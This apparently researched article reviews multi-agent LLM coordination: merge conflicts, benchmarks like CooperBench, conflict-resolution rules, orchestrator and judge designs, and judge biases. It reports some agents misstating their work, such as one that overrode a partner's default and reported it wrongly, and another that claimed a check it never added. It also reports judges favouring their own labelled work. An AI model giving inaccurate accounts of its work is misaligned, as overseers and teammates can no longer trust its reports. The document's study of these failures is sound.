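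A worker that finds a file growing too large can flag it, and the system then blocks further changes while another agent splits it up. Agents may also break shared code on purpose if they think it needs to change, leaving a comment that explains why. Everything that depends on the old code then stops compiling, so a conflict that could have gone unnoticed shows up as an error. The agents responsible for the affected parts find the comment when they investigate.

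Cursor tested the old and new systems by having each rebuild the database engine SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. After four hours, the new system passed 73–85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, compared with 11–77% for the old one. With Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours before Cursor paused it, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

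That drop overstates how much better the agents became at avoiding each other, because they also made far fewer changes. The old run made about 68,000 changes, at roughly 70 times the new run's pace, and had about one conflict per change. At a steady pace, the new run would have made about 1,900 changes in four hours, with at most one conflict for every two changes. Its true rate may be much lower, since the post gives only an upper limit.

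These posts are Cursor's reports on its own technology, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* points out that fleets of agents are now a core part of the company's product. Cursor changed the version control, prompts, reviews, design documents and merging at the same time, so the SQLite test can't show how much the neutral agent contributed. There is no controlled comparison of locks and version checks. The posts are most useful as a record of what went wrong with hundreds of agents, a scale that the experiments below don't reach.

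### Separate copies merged at the end

When agents work on separate copies of files, they discover collisions only when a program combines their changes. This works fairly well for code because most edits stay within a few lines, but agents that write prose tend to summarize and reorganize it. Chroma's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* reports that an early version of the company's shared knowledge base resolved conflicts with Git, which discarded more finished work than any other method Chroma tried.

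*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on 652 coding tasks from 12 open-source projects in four programming languages. Each task gives two agents different features to add to the same project. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote a joint solution to confirm that one program can contain both. But the features overlap, and in 77% of tasks the researchers' separate solutions conflict. Each agent sees only its own feature and works in an isolated copy of the project for up to 100 actions. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt.

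At the end, a program tries an ordinary Git merge. If that fails, it tries keeping both agents' versions of the clashing lines, and then calls a small language model trained to fix trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds if the combined code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, the researchers also assigned both features to one agent.

| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents add one each |
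|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% |

These percentages come from the paper's counts of solved tasks. Its text rounds the first two pairs' results to 25% and gives the loss from working together as 30%, 41% or about 50% in different places. By those counts, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents across the five models.

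On a subset of 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop is expected if each new agent brings another feature that has to work. A success rate of 68.6% for two features corresponds to about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so the extra agents probably also caused some of the drop, though the subset covers only three groups of features.

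### Why messages reduced conflicts but not failures

Khatua and colleagues repeated the tasks without the message tool. With GPT-5, an ordinary merge succeeded for 13.9% of pairs that could not communicate and 20.4% of pairs that could. After all three merging steps, the success rate was 27.9% with or without messages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, messages raised the success rate of an ordinary merge from 12.3% to 16.7%, but the rate after all three steps fell slightly, from 27.3% to 25.9%. The messages seem to have mainly prevented conflicts that a simple automatic merge could have repaired anyway, and they took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps.

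Pairs of agents that shared a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for other pairs, and the difference held at nearly every level of difficulty. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file paths. But one task from Jinja, a tool for generating text from templates, shows that agreeing on where to write is only part of the problem.

Two agents had to extend a Jinja function that groups items, such as users by city. One was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, which was supposed to be off by default. The other was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, almost all about which lines to edit. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent added both options itself, then reported that the case-sensitivity option was on by default. Nobody corrected it, and the task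 failed.

The prompt may have encouraged this. It included instructions that agents "must prevent any merge conflicts" and should divide files into exact line ranges, but none to agree on defaults or on how their code would fit together. An agent that followed it closely would mostly discuss line ranges. Khatua and colleagues write that improving the prompt helped only marginally, but the final prompt still has this emphasis.

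The researchers also read 50 failed runs by hand to find out what went wrong. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and its partner acted as if it hadn't. In one case, agent A said it would call a function that B was adding, and B said where the new code would go. A then wrote its part as though B's code would not exist.

Broken commitments accounted for another 32%. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 of a file, and its partner relied on that promise. The agent later reported that it had finished, but the merged program contained no such check. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as an agent asking which of two approaches its partner preferred and never getting an answer.

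A human programmer who doubted a colleague's promise could check the colleague's branch, but these agents could not see each other's copies. Khatua and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that training may add to the problem by teaching models to distrust claims they cannot check. Such distrust is sensible when dealing with strangers, but it makes working with a teammate harder.

A more practical response is to make promises easy to check. An agent's message can include the first line of a changed function, with its options and defaults. In the Jinja task, that would have put the two defaults side by side. The successful pairs did something similar when they named exact line ranges, confirmed each other's part, or offered two complete plans to choose from. A designer could also give each agent read access to the other's branch and add a test that runs the combined code before either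 agent stops.

### Newer models on harder collisions

The models tested in CooperBench are now about a year old. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* tested Claude Opus 4.8 and three newer open-weight models on 155 pairs of tasks. In 85 of these pairs, both agents have to change the same code in conflicting ways. For example, one task might require sorting a list without regard to capital letters, and the other might require support for descending order. A single sorting command can do both, but each agent would write a version that does only one. In the other 70 pairs, the agents write separate parts that have to fit together.

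| Arrangement | Clashing changes: Opus 4.8 / open-weight average | Parts that must fit: Opus 4.8 / open-weight average |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% / 60% | 86% / 72% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 16% / 19% | 57% / 53% |

Telling an agent that another one existed made no significant difference, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss while using more tokens. The agents usually discussed the right topics, but they read messages late or not at all, and sometimes agreed on a design without following it. Newer models therefore still break commitments, as the models tested in CooperBench did.

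Pairs of agents did better when they took turns, succeeding in around half of cases when the second agent started from the first one's finished code. This essentially locks the whole project and has the same drawback, since with 100 agents, one might have to wait for 99 others.

The researchers chose tasks that affect each other, so the low scores don't show how often ordinary parallel work fails. They kept a pair of clashing tasks only if merging two separately correct solutions failed, and a pair of parts that had to fit together only if neither part passed the shared test alone. Their agents also worked for different users and initially saw only their own requests. An orchestrator with one principal can show both requests to both agents, which should help, but probably not enough. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), two Claude models wrote parts of the same Python classes. Dividing the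 work lowered the success rate by 16–20 percentage points even when both agents had the same information about the class. Missing information accounted for another 11–15 points.

When two small tasks overlap heavily, the simplest solution is often to give both to one agent. In both benchmarks, a single agent did better than every arrangement that split the work between two simultaneous agents. Splitting makes more sense when the parts are large, mostly separate, or too urgent to do one after the other.

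### When several actions arrive at once

Under a version check, the first agent to submit has its change accepted, and the other has to adapt. Agent B had to fit its limit around A's date rule only because A finished two minutes earlier. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies how much such rules matter when several agents want the same space on a grid.

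The study compared five rules for settling conflicting requests. One handles requests in order of arrival and updates the grid after each. Another refuses all agents requesting the same space if it can't hold them all. The other three pick a winner by a fixed ranking, a random ticket, or a ranking that rotates each turn.

In the first test, six agents faced eight situations, and the researchers tried all 720 possible orders of arrival under each rule, for 28,800 trials in total. When requests were settled one at a time, the same requests produced four different outcomes in a contest for space and six when agents moved in a line. Order matters in a line because an agent can step forward only if the agent in front has already moved. Under the other four rules, the order of arrival did not affect where the agents ended up, as long as their rankings or tickets stayed the same.

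A rule that ignores the order of arrival can still work badly. In a longer test, either six agents had to get through a doorway within 24 turns, or four agents had to visit a shared hub and return.

| Rule | Agents through the doorway | Agents that visited the hub and returned |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone in a contest | 31% | 0% |
| Order of arrival | 90% | 100% |
| Fixed ranking | 92% | 100% |
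| Random ticket | 90% | 100% |
| Rotating ranking | 89% | 100% |

Refusing every agent left many stuck at the doorway, where 69% had at least eight failed attempts in a row, compared with 4–8% under the other four rules. The differences among those four are too small to favour one, although a fixed ranking always gives the same agent priority.

These agents followed a script that chose the shortest path. A language model might try something else after being refused, or give up, as Cursor's workers sometimes did with their own changes. The researchers also examined 5,379 actions proposed by language models in earlier runs and found no valid contest for the same space, so those runs can't show which rule works best in practice. The scripted results are still a reason not to tell both agents in a collision to withdraw and retry, because they may collide again. Choosing a winner avoids this,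 and recording how the system chose lets a reviewer reconstruct the result.

### Negotiating over a shared resource

A careful agent can usually keep both changes to a shared file, but a battery can't be charged and discharged at the same time. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* describes this conflict between two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents that controlled a simulated power grid. The cost agent wanted to run the diesel generators at 0.6 megawatts and discharge the batteries at about 0.34 megawatts. The resilience agent wanted to save fuel and charge the batteries at the same rate.

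The researchers compared direct negotiation, a mediator agent that suggested compromises, and a fixed formula. In each round of the formula, both agents submit proposals and a program computes a weighted average:

compromise = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Here x is an agent's proposal and w is its weight. Both weights start at 1. After that, an agent's weight is the distance from its first proposal to the last compromise, divided by the distance from its current proposal to that compromise, so an agent gains influence by moving closer to the compromise.

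For the diesel setting alone, the cost agent first proposes 0.6 and the resilience agent proposes 0, so the first compromise is 0.3. If the cost agent then lowers its proposal to 0.45, it halves its distance from the compromise, and its weight rises to 2. If the resilience agent stays at 0, its weight remains 1. The new compromise is (2 × 0.45 + 0) / 3 = 0.3, so it doesn't shift toward the resilience agent even though only the cost agent conceded. Equal weights would have lowered it to 0.225.

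Each method ran 20 times on the same hour of the day. In the table, 1 is the best possible result for an agent and 0 is the worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper concludes that more structure makes the results fairer and more consistent but less efficient. The averages support the loss of efficiency, since both agents did better under direct negotiation than under the formula, but they don't show the gain in fairness. The gap between the two agents was 0.07 under both negotiation and the formula, and 0.12 with the mediator. However, the researchers judged fairness from individual trials, and averages can hide unfair results that favour a different agent each time.

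In one set of trials in the paper, the agents reached agreement in five rounds by negotiating directly and in nine with the mediator. Under the formula, they still disagreed after ten rounds because the resilience agent would not let the batteries discharge, so the program imposed its last compromise. A power grid needs such a default because it must have a setting whether or not the agents agree. Pressure may also partly explain the quicker agreements. The published prompt for an agent with a mediator included a warning that the agent would "not be considered in the future" if it failed to reach agreement within ten rounds.

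One hour on one simulated grid is too little to rank the three methods in general. But all three did at least as well as the midpoint for both agents, because the agents could trade. The cost agent gave more weight to the batteries than the generators, so it gave up diesel power in return for some battery power. The same explanation probably applies elsewhere, but not to a dispute over a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay the $200 refund. There the agents have nothing to trade, so someone has to decide which side is right.

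## Handing the dispute to an orchestrator or judge agent

Suppose the orchestrator has to settle the refund dispute before the shop has said when its 30-day refund period begins. If it picked the more convincing message, it would be judging the writing as much as the case. A fixed procedure makes it look at the evidence first.

### A procedure for the refund dispute

The steps below combine features of several published systems. Researchers have tested some of the parts, but apparently not the whole sequence.

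1. Freeze the disputed action. The orchestrator blocks both the payment and the refusal, while the support agent can still tell the customer that a decision is coming. Like a lock, the freeze needs a time limit.
2. Collect each side's claim and evidence in the same format. The support agent submits "pay" with the delivery record. The policy agent submits "refuse" with the payment record and the shop's terms. The orchestrator should read the records themselves, because a summary might leave out the delivery date.
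3. Run any check that can decide the matter. The delivery record shows that the machine arrived 26 days ago, so the agents no longer disagree about the facts. A search of the shop's instructions and past rulings could also show when the 30 days begin, but here it finds nothing.
4. Rule on what remains. The only open question is what "within 30 days" means, and the orchestrator has no evidence about that. It therefore escalates, asking the shop whether the period starts at payment or at delivery.
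5. Record the ruling and the reason. If the shop answers "delivery", the record should include that answer, who gave it, both dates and the version of the terms.
6. Tell every agent that the ruling affects, including any that handle other refunds. Otherwise one of them may refuse the next customer on the old reading.
7. Limit reopening. The policy agent can reopen the case only with evidence that the orchestrator did not have, such as newer terms. If an agent disputes the second ruling as well, the case goes to a person.

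The check matters most, because it can end a dispute without anyone judging an argument. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from judges that only read an answer to judges that verify it by running something. Another safeguard is to restrict what the arbiter can decide. *From Retrieval to Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that uses microscope images of cells to predict how a drug works. Its arbiter can't search for evidence or invent an answer, and must choose a candidate with a recorded history of evidence. A program with fixed rules then checks the choice, and if the choice fails, the system uses the best candidate that passes. The shop could use a similar program to block any refund larger than the original payment, even if the orchestrator had approved it.

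All seven steps make sense when a wrong ruling would be harmful or hard to undo, but they would be excessive for a dispute over a variable name.

### Five possible rulings

The orchestrator can choose one side, combine the two, have the work redone, split the work differently, or escalate.

Choosing one side suits a yes-or-no question when the evidence favours one answer. Combining the two positions works when both can be partly right, as when two coding agents have each added a useful feature. It works poorly for the refund because the customer is owed either $200 or nothing, depending on how the shop reads its terms, so paying $100 would be wrong either way, even if it looked fair.

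An orchestrator should have the work redone if both answers depend on the same doubtful step. This requires another run, but can produce a correct answer that neither agent had. If the dispute is over the plan, the orchestrator should split the work differently. For example, when Anthropic's two workers both investigated 2025 supply chains, their lead agent could have given one of them a different year. The orchestrator should escalate when it lacks the information or authority to decide.

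Models may rarely escalate a conflict unless told to. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) studied how models respond to two conflicting instructions of equal authority. In one scoring, one instruction prevailed in 47% of cases, the model compromised in 29%, kept the two apart in 22%, and refused in 2%. Of the compromises, 54% were off the midpoint between the two instructions, so an apparent compromise can still favour one side. These models were following instructions, not ruling on a dispute between agents, but an orchestrator may also tend to settle conflicts without saying so.

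*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little evidence. An orchestrator could treat that answer as a reason to run another check or escalate.

### Choosing the arbiter

Agents cannot sway a priority rule by writing well. It suits disputes in which either result is acceptable and one agent has to go first. The ranking should not depend on which agent responds first, because Chen and colleagues found that the order of arrival can change the outcome.

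The orchestrator knows why it divided the work as it did, but its plan may have caused the dispute. For example, if it told the policy agent to apply the terms strictly, the orchestrator is partly responsible for the refusal. A fresh judge agent did not make the plan and has no reason to defend it, but it knows only what it receives. The orchestrator's summary may repeat the orchestrator's mistake, so sending the judge the original request and both sides' evidence is safer.

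A designer might also use a different model as the judge, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models share many errors, even when different companies built them. A judge with the delivery record will probably do better than a different model without it.

When agents with different aims disagree, a designer can give the arbiter explicit weights. The adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) scores the challenge and the rebuttal for logic and ethics, using weights and a decision threshold set in advance. A shop could set weights for keeping customers and avoiding losses. The scores would still come from a language model, but the shop could see the trade-off and change it.

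### The ceiling on arbitration

An arbiter that steps in only when agents disagree can improve outcomes only in those cases. Suppose a team's agents agree in 80 of 100 cases and are right in 90% of them. In the other 20, the majority is right 60% of the time.

| Who decides the disputes | Right when agents agree | Right when they disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72 | 12 | 84 |
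| Arbiter right in 70% of disputes | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| Perfect arbiter | 72 | 20 | 92 |

If a is the share of cases in which agents agree, r is their accuracy in those cases and s is the accuracy of whoever decides the rest, then:

overall accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × s

Even a perfect arbiter leaves eight errors, because in eight cases the agents agree on a wrong answer and the dispute never reaches it. Raising accuracy in the cases where the agents agree from 90% to 95% would add four points to overall accuracy, twice as much as the arbiter that is right 70% of the time.

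An arbiter that can only choose among the agents' answers also fails when none of them is right. Suppose this happens in four of the eight disputes that the majority gets wrong. The arbiter could then reach at most 88% accuracy.

The limit can be much lower in practice. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three small agents answer multi-hop questions from MuSiQue and trivia questions from TriviaQA, then used different methods to choose among the same answers. In the table, the last row and the share of TriviaQA questions with agreement follow from the paper's other figures.

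| | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which all three agents agreed | 40% | 48% |
| Accuracy when they agreed | 37.6% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy of a vote when they disagreed | 24.6% | 44.0% |
| Overall accuracy of a vote | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| Overall accuracy of a judge that reads every agent's reasoning | 30.5% | 58.5% |
| Overall accuracy of a trained auditor | 34.2% | 63.4% |
| Best possible choice among the agents' answers | 41.7% | 69.4% |

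In 83% of the cases where the vote was wrong on MuSiQue, and 76% on TriviaQA, no agent had given the right answer, so a judge choosing among their answers could not have picked it. This may help explain why adding a supervisor reduced oscillation but not failures in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*.

### Why the auditor did better than the judge

The ordinary judge did no better than a vote on MuSiQue and slightly worse on TriviaQA because it overturned too many correct answers. The paper's figures imply that, on about 3,000 TriviaQA questions, the judge corrected about 150 wrong votes and overturned about 190 right ones, while the trained auditor corrected about 140 and overturned about 30.

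To prepare a case for the auditor, a program splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges similar steps into a tree. Where the agents diverge, the auditor gets the steps they share and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the branch with better support. In the refund dispute, both agents agree on the payment date and the 30-day limit but count from different days. The auditor would get that disagreement without the rest of their messages. In the main experiments, this method used 45% fewer tokens than having a judge read everything.

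Yang and colleagues also tested the auditor without special training, and it still beat the vote by 2.5 points on MuSiQue and 1.1 on TriviaQA. This suggests comparing the agents where they diverge is useful in itself. But the agents ran on models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the advantage shrank as the models improved. On school maths, where a vote with the strongest model scored about 93%, even the trained auditor added less than one point.

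### Preferences for length, formatting and order

Judges can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its correctness. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured this with pairs of answers that differed only in length or formatting, so an unbiased judge would call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other. A score of 1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

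| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time, so any gain in readability explains only part of the preference. An agent that submits a bulleted list could therefore beat one that submits the same facts in a paragraph. An orchestrator can reduce this risk by putting both claims into the same plain format before anyone judges them.

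Soumik found almost no preference for the first answer, with scores of at most 0.04, but the test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognize as a tie. Order may matter more when the answers differ and both seem plausible. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the branches, the trained auditor's decision changed on 11.9% of MuSiQue questions and 6.1% of TriviaQA questions, although its overall accuracy barely moved. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found that some judges of images and text were sensitive to order. The order of the messages can therefore decide some disputes even when a judge looks fair on average.

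One remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik combined this with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance. Asking twice doubles the number of calls, but a tie is useful in arbitration because it indicates that the evidence may not be strong enough to decide the case.

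### Does an arbiter defend its own plan?

A judge may prefer its own work either because it recognizes the style or because it knows who produced it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes by using a task that involved no writing. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 ideas for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then scored their own selections and one another's on a seven-point scale.

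When the models did not know who had made a selection, they showed no overall preference for their own, after adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. The researchers then labelled each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's. Half the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

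This is fairly good evidence for hiding authorship from a judge. It is weaker evidence that an orchestrator will defend its plan, because choosing story ideas is a matter of taste and none of the models had spent a long run carrying out the idea it chose. An orchestrator's history also shows which plan it made, so removing the label would not hide authorship from it. If the dispute concerns the plan, a fresh judge that sees both proposals without names is safer.

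### When the orchestrator is the weak point

An unbiased orchestrator can still fail if it loses track of the case or cannot make sense of the reports. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute an average of 67.7% of failures to the orchestrator across four teams of agents, which handled research reports, coding, web browsing and document retrieval. Each team had a GPT-4o orchestrator and GPT-4 or GPT-4o workers. After the teams ran on seven benchmarks, human annotators assigned each failure either to the orchestrator, for bad planning or choosing the wrong worker, or to a worker, for misusing a tool.

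The orchestrator's share was highest in the retrieval team, at 79.0%. On difficult questions, that orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports from its searchers. Orchestrators also failed to keep track of what the team had already done, so they repeated work or stopped too early. Workers had their largest share, 36.2%, in the web-browsing team.

The study does not report how many failures the annotators read or how often they agreed. The annotators had only two categories, so a failure that began with a worker and got worse under the orchestrator had to go into one of them. Zhu and colleagues say that orchestrators often absorb workers' mistakes and that this extra load may partly explain the orchestrators' higher share of failures. GPT-4o is also an old model.

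The 67.7% therefore doesn't show that a team would do better without an orchestrator. Someone would still have to plan the work and reconcile the reports. Testing that requires comparing teams with and without central control, as Kim and colleagues did. The figure does suggest that a designer should check the orchestrator's work as carefully as the workers'. For instance, the orchestrator could mark each worker's main claim as accepted, rejected or unresolved, so that a reviewer would notice if the orchestrator had ignored a report.

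Making the orchestrator reason for longer may not help. In a separate test on 679 tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 got 25.1% of steps right with high reasoning effort and 30.2% with low effort, which used about 69% fewer tokens. They think the model's own reasoning drew its attention away from the workers' reports and the instructions. That is plausible, but the test varied only the reasoning effort, so it cannot confirm the cause. One orchestrator can also handle only a limited number of disputes, as Cursor found when its integrator became a bottleneck.

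### ODSA, an orchestrator that leaves the solving to workers

*ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) describes an orchestrator that never attempts the problem, so it has no answer of its own to defend. It directs workers, which are fresh calls to the same model, and chooses among three actions.

The orchestrator can ask a worker to solve the problem with a particular approach. It can also give several solutions to another worker, which looks for errors in them and writes its own answer. When the orchestrator proposes a final answer, a verifier tries to refute it. If the verifier disagrees, it supplies a rival answer, which joins the other candidates. The orchestrator should then have a worker compare both sides.

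ODSA also limits reopening. The verifier checks each candidate only once, and the fifth proposal becomes final without a check. Otherwise, a verifier that rejected everything could keep the run going forever.

Meng and Zhang tested ODSA on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They ran each test three times. All the methods below except the single attempt had roughly the same budget.

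| Method | Expert questions: Gemma 4 / GPT-OSS-120B / DeepSeek V4 Flash | Programming: same models |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 42.7% / 45.3% / 62.0% | 81.3% / 86.7% / 98.7% |
| Majority vote | 44.7% / 49.3% / 65.3% | Not tested |
| One worker picks the best solution | 37.3% / 53.3% / 74.7% | 78.7% / 88.0% / 99.3% |
| One worker reads all solutions and writes a new one | 60.7% / 52.7% / 69.3% | 90.0% / 90.0% / 98.7% |
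| ODSA | 60.7% / 50.0% / 75.3% | 95.3% / 90.0% / 99.3% |

ODSA scored an average of 9.0 points higher than a single attempt, at 9 to 22 times the cost. Writing a new solution from all the others, without an orchestrator, gained 7.4 points. Each test had only 50 problems, so one problem is worth two points, and the difference between these methods could easily be due to chance.

The table also compares picking one solution with combining them into a new one, and neither is always better. On the expert questions, DeepSeek did better by picking, while Gemma did much better by combining. However, Gemma's low score for picking is mostly due to a formatting problem. Gemma often replied in prose, and the program took the first number in the reply as its choice.

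Meng and Zhang argue that ODSA's strength is recognizing a right answer once a worker has found one. On the expert questions, ODSA returned a right answer 81–82% of the time when it had at least one among its candidates, compared with 46–80% for the other methods. But it seems to have found right answers less often. With GPT-OSS, its accuracy and selection rate imply that it had a right answer for about 62% of questions, compared with about 72% for the method that picked the best of many independent solutions. That would explain why ODSA scored lower than that method despite choosing better.

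It is also unclear whether letting a verifier reopen decisions helps. When the researchers removed the verifier, accuracy on the expert questions fell by 4.0 points with GPT-OSS and 3.3 with DeepSeek, but rose by 3.3 with Gemma. These changes are small compared with the variation between runs, and removing the verifier cut the cost by a quarter to a half. At most 12% of final answers were the verifier's own, while 49–77% came from comparisons. A team could start by allowing one appeal per ruling, and allow more only if appeals correct more rulings than they spoil.

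## When central coordination helps: the controlled comparisons

An orchestrator can resolve disputes well and still make a team perform worse, because dividing work, passing messages and checking reports all take effort that a single agent would spend on the task. Kim and colleagues tested whether coordination improves results enough to justify that effort. They gave the same tasks, tools and prompts to a single agent and to the four kinds of team described at the start: independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid. The independent, centralized and decentralized teams each had three workers, and the centralized team also had an orchestrator.

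The agents ran on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all at least a year old now. A configuration is one model in one design on one benchmark. The first version of the study, from December 2025, had 180 configurations on four benchmarks. The 2026 revision added two benchmarks, bringing the total to 260 configurations. According to *PACE* (2026), a later paper on separating the effects of coordination from those of extra compute, the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

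### Results on six kinds of task

The last three columns show the percentage change in each team's success rate relative to the single agent. For example, +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points. The decentralized result for terminal tasks is derived from the paper's results for each model.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
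| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Terminal (command-line) tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Across all tasks and team designs, using several agents changed the success rate by an average of −0.3%, but the effect varied greatly between tasks. Centralized teams gained about 1% on average, but excluding the financial analysis task, they lost about 15%. Decentralized teams did better than centralized ones on four of the six tasks.

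Kim and colleagues read the traces to see why financial analysis and planning had such different results. In a financial task, one worker could study news and regulation, another the company's filings, and a third the effect on its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent did these searches one after another and covered less. The planning tasks were mostly short sequences in which each step depended on the last. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

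Even on financial analysis, the orchestrator probably accounts for only part of the gain. Independent teams, whose workers never communicated, reached about 55%. So about 20 of the 28 points came without any coordination, perhaps because three agents searched more sources than one. The orchestrator added about eight points to that, only two more than debate between the workers added.

The results for software bugs and terminal tasks are less certain. Each configuration had only 20 tasks, so one task was worth five points, and a typical 95% confidence interval extended about 20 points either way.

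### Whether the budgets were equal

Kim and colleagues report that all the designs had the same budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns and a centralized team 27.7, so the single agent would have had about 670 tokens per turn and the team about 170. This would explain why coordination is so harmful on tasks that need careful thought at each step.

However, other figures in the paper suggest that the budgets weren't equal. Single agents and centralized teams had almost the same average success rate on the four original benchmarks (46.6% and 46.3%), so if they had used equal numbers of tokens, their success per 1,000 tokens would also have been almost equal. The paper instead gives 67.7 for single agents and 21.5 for centralized teams, which suggests that the teams used about three times as many tokens. A single agent was also limited to 10 steps,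 while a centralized team's three workers could take up to 45 in total (three steps each per round, for up to five rounds).

According to *PACE*, a comparison shows that teams do worse only if the single agent used no more compute than the team, and it shows that coordination caused a gain only if the single agent used at least as much. If the teams did use more, the losses on planning are still good evidence against splitting that kind of task, but some of the gain on financial analysis may have come from the extra compute.

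### The 45% threshold

The best-known result of the study is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues derived this threshold from a regression, an equation fitted to all the configurations. In simplified form, the part that describes the benefit of more agents is:

benefit of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × P

Here P is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations above or below its average. The benefit is zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, the equation predicts that extra agents do harm.

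The converted threshold looks slightly low, since it is supposed to be above the average single-agent success rate, which was about 46%. It is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155. If one standard deviation is 20 percentage points, that interval alone would put the threshold anywhere from about 40% to 59%.

The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks, so they provide much less evidence than 260 independent configurations would. The interaction between single-agent success and team size has a p-value of 0.004 if all 260 count as independent. After a correction for results from the same benchmark, it rises to 0.105, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) also points this out, and notes that Kim and colleagues present the threshold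 as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law.

Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding, because the term for single-agent success in their equation remains significant after the correction (p = 0.004). But that term shows that teams tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well, as expected. It doesn't measure whether the benefit of a team shrinks.

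They also report that the threshold correctly predicted the result for 94% of 16 pairs of model and benchmark, or 15 pairs. This matches their results if a team "helps" whenever the best of the four designs beats the single agent. With so few tasks, the best of four will often win by luck. For example, GPT-5 nano on terminal tasks counts as a correct prediction because one design solved six tasks and the single agent solved five. Comparing the single agent with the average of the four designs instead gives 13 correct predictions out of 16.

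The relative benefit also has to shrink somewhat as an agent's own success rate rises, because no team can succeed more than 100% of the time. An agent that already succeeds 63% of the time, for example, cannot improve by 80%. *PACE* recommends comparing the odds of success, p / (1 − p), for this reason. Improving from 80% to 90% raises the odds from 4 to 9, while improving from 30% to 40% raises them less, from 0.43 to 0.67.

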